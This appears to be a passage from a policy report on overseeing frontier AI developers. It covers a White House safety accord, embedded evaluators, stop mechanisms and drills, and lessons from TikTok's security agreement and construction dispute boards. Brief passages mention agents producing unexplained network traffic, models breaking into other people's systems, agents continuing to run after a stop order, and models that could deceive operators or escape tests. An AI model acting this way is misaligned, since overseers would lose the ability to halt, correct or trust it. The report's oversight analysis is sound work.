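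Another route would be a separate standards body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report from mid-September that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision and can fine or expel them. A similar body could give all six auditors the same tests to run. The talks began before the accord, and it isn't clear whether the signatories' regular meetings will continue them.

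The accord's most serious omission is that it doesn't require a company to stop when a safeguard fails. Suppose an auditor discovers the day before a launch that the monitoring software for hacking attempts has been off for three weeks. The board committee would have to make sure it was fixed, but the company wouldn't have to postpone the launch or find out what the model did in those three weeks. OpenAI's safety committee could halt the release, but that power comes from the company's undertakings to California and Delaware, not from the accord.

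### Auditors and embedded evaluators

The accord lets a company choose between an auditor and an evaluator. Two signatories had already promised more than an occasional audit. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount.

An embedded evaluator can notice things a visiting auditor would miss. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI could have asked about the agents' odd traffic in May, two months before an audit revealed its significance. Embedding suits unforeseen risks because the evaluator need not know in advance what to request.

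Anthropic cited bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the plan but argue that it leaves out the features that make bank supervisors effective. A bank can't stop its supervisor's pay after an unwelcome decision. The supervisor also follows a series of steps, from a question to a warning to an order, and both sides know the next one in advance. Above all, the supervisor can act, for example by freezing a product. As far as the four researchers could see, no developer had said who outside the company could stop anything.

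"The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" proposes that participating developers contribute to a common fund, from which an independent body would pay the evaluators. An evaluator with a concern would take it to a named executive, then to the company's board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The head of the evaluators, whom the company could not dismiss, could stop three actions: starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a sandbox.

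The four researchers acknowledge that a developer might leave the arrangement if faced with a stop that would waste years of work. A company that accepted such a stop alone would also be at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore suggest that the power take effect only after a set number of developers have signed. The six companies that have already signed the accord could adopt such a clause together if antitrust law allowed it.

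Evaluators given formal powers might not use them. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An evaluator who works beside a company's staff every day may find it even harder to order them to stop.

It is unclear how much access Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators since September. In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues still described Anthropic's plan as a promise. If evaluators have started work, it would help to know how many there are, which systems they can see, whether they may publish, and who can end their contracts. Both companies could also count an embedded evaluator as the outside check that the accord requires.

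An ordinary auditor would be enough for the other signatories. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company, Schellman, sells AI assurance services, so she would benefit from stricter rules for AI auditors, but the question is a good one because nothing in the accord prevents a company from hiring the least rigorous auditor. California has just passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, and the signatories could agree to use only auditors validated through it.

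### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Four officials lead it: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and OpenAI; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

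Its task is to coordinate the federal government's efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It has 120 days to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, and to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. The report is due on 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement.

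Nothing published so far gives the Force power over the companies. A president can set up a group to coordinate federal agencies, but he generally needs a statute to give it power to inspect a private company's models or halt a release. As far as outsiders can tell, the Force is therefore an advisory body, and it has a stated purpose of keeping America ahead. If its staff learned of a danger that called for a long delay, recommending that delay would seem to conflict with this purpose.

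But its leaders have considerable power in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency can sue a company for deceiving consumers or colluding with rivals, and Michael wrote the memo behind the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A developer that receives a request from the Force will know this. Ferguson's position could also help the accord, because the companies could ask him which joint standards his agency would consider lawful.

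### The dates agreed in December

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of all six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report, links the meeting to Clayton's Force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the first deadlines under the accord, which the White House announced after the meeting. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) has a fuller quotation on the technical controls. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its account otherwise largely matches CNA's.

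| Deadline | What the companies agreed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Whom they hire, and what the auditor may see |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a "roadmap and timeline" for technical controls on their models | When the controls will start working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards" for their controls | Whether all six use the same standards |
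| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet and review compliance | What happens if it does not meet |

The deadlines make the accord easier to check, since by the new year each company will either have an auditor or not. But the order is awkward because the auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first they may have nothing agreed to audit against. This could be an advantage if the companies let the auditors help write the standards. If not, the auditors will have to judge each company by whatever standards it has written for itself.

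The technical controls, which are supposed to stop models from entering other people's systems, have no starting date. The companies only have to produce a plan by the end of December. Setting up the internal teams may not take much work either, because many developers already have safety teams and can give one of them the job.

It is unclear which steps each company had taken by the meeting. A company may well have appointed an auditor without announcing it. The six roadmaps will probably be the first public evidence, and comparing them could be informative.

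The meeting also dealt with AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. The accord doesn't specifically name this danger. Officials and companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Regular meetings can help with surprises like this because the people who need to discuss them already have a reason to meet. But the statement, as reported, gave no evidence for the assessment, and the companies that made the discoveries have an interest in a reassuring answer.

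### A name, a date, a number and a stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test that requires promises like these to have a named decider, a date, a number and a stop. The decider must be a person with authority over the decision, not a committee or a job title. A company that has neither used its stop nor tested it in front of independent observers can still pass if it openly admits this.

The September text failed on all four points. Six executives signed it alongside Trump, but it makes none of them responsible for a particular decision, referring instead to teams, auditors and committees. The December meeting added dates. There are still no figures, such as how many releases a committee has reviewed, and the accord has no stopping mechanism that anyone could test.

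Any of the six companies could pass this test without waiting for the others, though the test may seem harsh for a one-page framework. A company could publish the name of the executive who can halt a training run and the date she received that power. It could also report, for example, that staff challenged 40 decisions last year and she changed 6 of them, and that she stopped a run in a March drill timed by an outside evaluator. None of this would reveal to a competitor how the company trains its models.

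The test has limits, which the researchers partly acknowledge. A company could name someone who never refuses anything, or encourage staff to file trivial challenges to improve its numbers. Many stops might result from either close supervision or poor engineering, so the researchers give more weight to how many decisions changed after a challenge. They also disclose that three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies keeping such records.

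The drill is the most valuable part for unforeseen risks. The executive needs to know that the command to stop a run works and how long it takes, but she does not need to know in advance why she will one day have to use it. A drill could show, for instance, that some agents keep working for 20 minutes after she gives the order because they run on a cloud provider's servers. The company could then fix the delay before an agent did something nobody had planned for.

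## How standing bodies worked in two older kinds of agreement

The board committees in the White House accord are not due to meet until the end of January 2027, and few of the other bodies in the AI agreements are much more than two years old, so older agreements give a better idea of how such bodies perform. TikTok and the American government spent about two years on an agreement built around a security committee, which the government then refused to sign. Builders and their clients have used small standing panels for fifty years and are mostly pleased with them.

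### TikTok's draft agreement

TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is based in China. American officials feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect data on Americans or secretly influence what they watched. In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell everything that supported TikTok's American business. He acted on a referral from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agency heads that reviews foreign takeovers. ByteDance sued, and in February 2021 the court paused the case so the two sides could look for an alternative. TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls and nine written presentations over the next two years, according to the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024).

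TikTok's last draft, dated 23 August 2022, fills 103 pages of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), a collection of documents from the later litigation. The table lists four of the draft's main terms and officials' doubts about each.

| Term | What the draft required | What officials doubted |
|---|---|---|
| A separate American company | ByteDance would pay for TikTok U.S. Data Security but could not try to influence its management. | Its staff might still do what ByteDance wanted. |
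| Limits on data | Most personal data would stay out of ByteDance's reach, with some exceptions. | Some data would still go to China. |
| Code inspection | Oracle, an American cloud company, would inspect the source code and finish a first review in 180 days. | China could influence users through commercial features that a code review would miss. |
| Temporary suspension | The government could shut down the app if TikTok ran unreviewed code or mishandled protected data. | The government could not act on its own view of some other risk. |

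Three directors would run the new company. They would have to be American citizens who had never worked for ByteDance, and officials could reject any nominee within 21 days. They would also form a security committee with "full and sole authority" over data security, cybersecurity and national security. TikTok could not dismiss a director without the government's written consent, but the government could have one removed within two days for serious misconduct. The directors would also have to put national security, as officials defined it, ahead of the company's interests.

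No AI developer is known to have offered a government this much control over one of its committees. The draft also included terms for unforeseen situations. For example, it called for a broad reading of the word "access", so that TikTok could not get around the limits on data through a method that nobody had listed. It also left the definition of national security to the government, so the definition could change without an amendment.

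### Why officials refused to sign

Officials said the most fundamental problems were the remaining flow of data to China and ByteDance's continuing control. Another draft might have reduced both. Their other main objection was much harder to fix that way, because they did not think they could tell whether TikTok was keeping its promises. They lacked the staff and technical means to monitor it, so they could not deter a breach, and they did not trust ByteDance to comply without monitoring.

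Suppose a secret breach is worth 10 to a company and officials would detect one breach in fifty. The penalty must then exceed 500 to deter the company. If officials could detect half of all breaches, a penalty of just over 20 would be enough. Shutting down an app with about 170 million American users is a huge penalty, but under the draft it depended on someone noticing unreviewed code or mishandled data.

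More detail would not have solved this. The draft required the new company to send officials the full minutes of every board meeting within seven days, but an instruction phoned to an engineer from Beijing would not appear in them.

TikTok replied that the draft provided for anonymised data, that Oracle could speed up its review with standard industry methods, and that no comparable agreement had given the government such a strong power of suspension. *Brief of National Security Professors Aaronson, Edgar, and Klein as Amicus Curiae* (2024) also argued that the draft's safeguards were unprecedented. TikTok voluntarily put parts of the plan into effect. According to TikTok, Oracle started reviewing the app's code in August 2022, although a later TikTok timeline gives July 2023 as the start of Oracle's review of the entire code.

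TikTok's best point was that the government admitted it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. The government relied instead on what ByteDance had done in other countries and on a prediction that TikTok would try to comply if China asked.

### The court's answer

In April 2024, Congress passed a law that banned TikTok from American app stores unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok argued that the draft agreement would have protected the country with less harm to free speech. On 6 December, the D.C. Circuit upheld the law. It held that TikTok and the government agreed on the facts but judged them differently. Both accepted, for instance, that Oracle would review the code, but they disagreed on whether the review would be good enough. The judges would not replace the government's judgement with their own.

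The court also accepted that the government "need not wait for a risk to materialize before acting", as quoted in Debevoise's *National Security Update* (2024). A company that has broken no rule therefore has limited protection if the government expects it to break one. The same court was similarly deferential in 2026, when it upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

The long negotiations helped the government in court. According to CBS News, the court said the years officials had spent on possible remedies weighed "heavily in favor of the Act". Officials had tried a milder measure and could explain why they thought it inadequate. Hegseth had failed to do this before he designated Anthropic under the statute at issue in California.

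On 13 December 2024, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the law during an appeal (*Order*, 2024). The Supreme Court took the case five days later and upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement, and in January 2026 a joint venture in which ByteDance has a minority stake took over the American business.

Selling TikTok could address the government's fears because they were about who owned it. A sale would do much less about a dangerous AI model, which could deceive its operators or escape from a test no matter who owned it. A government that can't verify a developer's promises therefore has to improve its monitoring, restrict the model or accept the risk.

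### How a dispute board works

A dispute board is a panel, usually of one or three people, that a client and a contractor appoint around the time they sign a construction contract. *Dispute Boards*, a presentation by the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, which promotes such boards, describes the members as independent and technically qualified.

Glover (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Dispute Boards*, traces dispute boards to the Eisenhower Tunnel in Colorado. The state had paid about $50 million in claims over the first bore, so in 1975 it included a board of two engineers and a lawyer in the contract for the second. The board had no disputes to settle for more than two years, and in the end there were four small claims, the largest for $550,000. James Zack Consulting notes that early American boards worked almost entirely on tunnels. They are a useful comparison for unforeseen risks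 because tunnel builders can't know exactly what ground they will meet until they dig.

In a common arrangement, each side proposes one member for the other to approve, and those two help choose the chair. The parties look for impartial people who know the relevant kind of project and have enough free time over several years. They normally split the cost equally. One survey put the cost at 0.05% to 0.5% of the contract value, or $100,000 to $1 million for a $200 million tunnel. Hong Kong's airport project had a standing group of six people with different expertise and drew one or three of them for each dispute, according to the Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Dispute Boards Resolving Construction Disputes in Real Time* (2012). An AI agreement could use a similar group to have both a biologist and a security engineer available before anyone knew which one would be needed.

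Suppose a contractor hits a water-filled fault that the ground survey missed and wants $2 million for pumps. The dispute board already knows the site because it meets the parties there, monthly at first and then quarterly. At the next meeting, it may give an informal opinion, and the parties often settle. If they don't, either party can formally refer the dispute to the board, which studies the documents, hears both sides and issues a written finding. A party that still disagrees can go to arbitration or court. Macedo Moreira, in *Dispute Boards in International Construction Law*, finds that the main sets of rules agree on independence, early appointment and informal help but differ on enforcement.

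### Recommendations and decisions

American boards usually make recommendations, which either side may reject. Boards on international projects more often make decisions, which the parties have to follow unless an arbitrator later changes them. The *2024 Dispute Boards International Survey* (Nazzini and Macedo Moreira, 2024) found no significant difference between compliance with recommendations and compliance with decisions.

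California's transport department, Caltrans, has unusually detailed figures. Of 1,182 issues, its boards decided 48% for the contractor and 37% for Caltrans, and split the rest. When a board favored one side, the other accepted the recommendation only about half the time (57% for Caltrans and 44% for contractors). Yet arbitration filings fell from 57 in 1998, before Caltrans made boards compulsory on large projects, to an average of 17 a year between 2013 and 2017. Many parties probably rejected the board's figure but then used it as the starting point for a settlement.

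An advisory body can therefore be useful even if the parties often disagree with it, as long as they have to respond. Staff at Colorado's transport department still wanted their boards to be "more binding", because they thought it was too easy to reject a recommendation.

### How far to trust the success rates

The highest success rates come from the foundation itself, in DRBF's *Dispute Board FAQs* and in a count of Australian projects by the DRBF.

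| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DRBF, from its own database and clients' studies | Recommendations and decisions | 85–98% went no further. |
| DRBF | Disputes on 117 Australian projects up to March 2024 | The parties resolved all of them within the board process. |
| Geoff Smith and Leo Grutters, in a DRBF survey presented in 2018 | 512 decisions or recommendations | The parties complied with 66% at once, and 6% went to arbitration. |
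| Nazzini and Macedo Moreira | Experience with 4,019 boards, as reported by people and organisations involved | Most reported that arbitration or litigation followed 0–10% of the time. |
| Florida's transport department | 63 claims, 2016–2022 | The parties accepted 39 outcomes and rejected 22, with two unknown. |

These counts measure different things. A dispute that "went no further" may have ended because the parties thought the board was right, or because one of them could not afford arbitration. Arbitrators overturned only 7 of the 512 findings in the 2018 survey, but that is more than a fifth of the 32 that the parties took to arbitration.

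Selection bias is a bigger problem. Companies that agree to a board may be more cooperative to begin with, and those that distrust the idea delete it from the contract. In the 2024 survey, 26% of the companies and other organisations that use boards said they had discussed including one and then decided against it, mostly because of the cost. Survey respondents are also often enthusiasts. Only 116 of 929 people replied to a 2010 survey by the foundation, and 72% of those were members. Glover considers the evidence for boards conclusive. He discloses that he was the foundation's president when he wrote his review and that he had helped to steer the 2024 survey. The National Academies' *Resolving Construction Disputes* (2024) avoided percentages for some of its survey results because too few people had answered every question.

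Project data are better evidence than opinions. An audit in Florida found that projects with boards ran 1.84% over schedule on average, compared with 19.1% for those without. Cost overruns were 12.12% with boards and 17.89% without. However, the dollar amounts in the audit imply that the average project with a board cost about $14 million, and the average project without one only about $8 million. The larger projects may have had better managers, so the boards may not explain the whole difference. The evidence shows that boards can work well where both sides want them, but not how much they would help hostile parties.

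### Which conditions carry over to AI

Appointing a panel early should be at least as useful in AI as in construction. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether Amazon's method gave users the abilities of Mythos. Three experts who had known the model since before its launch could have spent the weekend trying the method on tasks that weaker models fail. If a panel had been appointed after the shutdown, the two sides would first have had to agree on its members, who would then have had to get access and learn how the safeguards worked.

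A board also needs access to the facts. This is easier in construction, where both parties can go into the tunnel and see the water. An AI panel would need test results, records of what agents did and, for some disputes, information about how a customer used the model. A panel that only hears disputes would not have solved the problem with TikTok, because nobody can refer a breach that they haven't noticed. An agreement would also need inspectors or monitoring to find breaches.

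Joint trust may be the hardest condition to meet. Both sides approve a dispute board and pay for it. TikTok's security directors would have owed their first loyalty to the government, while OpenAI's safety committee members serve on the nonprofit's board. The Pentagon's planned working group would belong to the customer. None of the AI bodies is known to have members whom the developer and the government jointly chose and pay equally. Such a panel would cost little to try, and the two sides could limit it at first to technical questions, such as what a jailbreak makes possible.

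Secrecy would make this trust harder to build. Caltrans could tally its boards' rulings on more than a thousand issues, which helps future contractors judge whether the boards are fair. A panel on classified uses could publish very little. Its members would also need security clearances, so the government could in effect remove a member it disliked by withdrawing that person's clearance. The two sides could reduce this risk by agreeing on a list of cleared substitutes at the start.

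Most construction disputes are about money, so the contractor can keep working and the loser can pay later. But an AI developer can't recall a model's weights once someone has stolen them, so an AI agreement has to specify what happens while the panel is deciding. It could provide for a short, limited suspension, like the one that might have suited the Fable 5 dispute. The panel could extend the suspension if the evidence was still unclear, or award the developer compensation if the warning proved wrong.

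Construction boards also seldom deal with a party that can change the law to get its way. Public bodies can cooperate with a board: Caltrans, a state agency, accepted unfavourable recommendations more often than contractors did. But California had little reason to pass a law over the cost of a few pumps, while Congress passed one specifically about TikTok. A panel cannot prevent such a law, though a developer could still show a court that independent experts, whom the government had helped to choose, had recommended something milder. The TikTok ruling suggests that judges might give that evidence limited weight once officials invoked national security.
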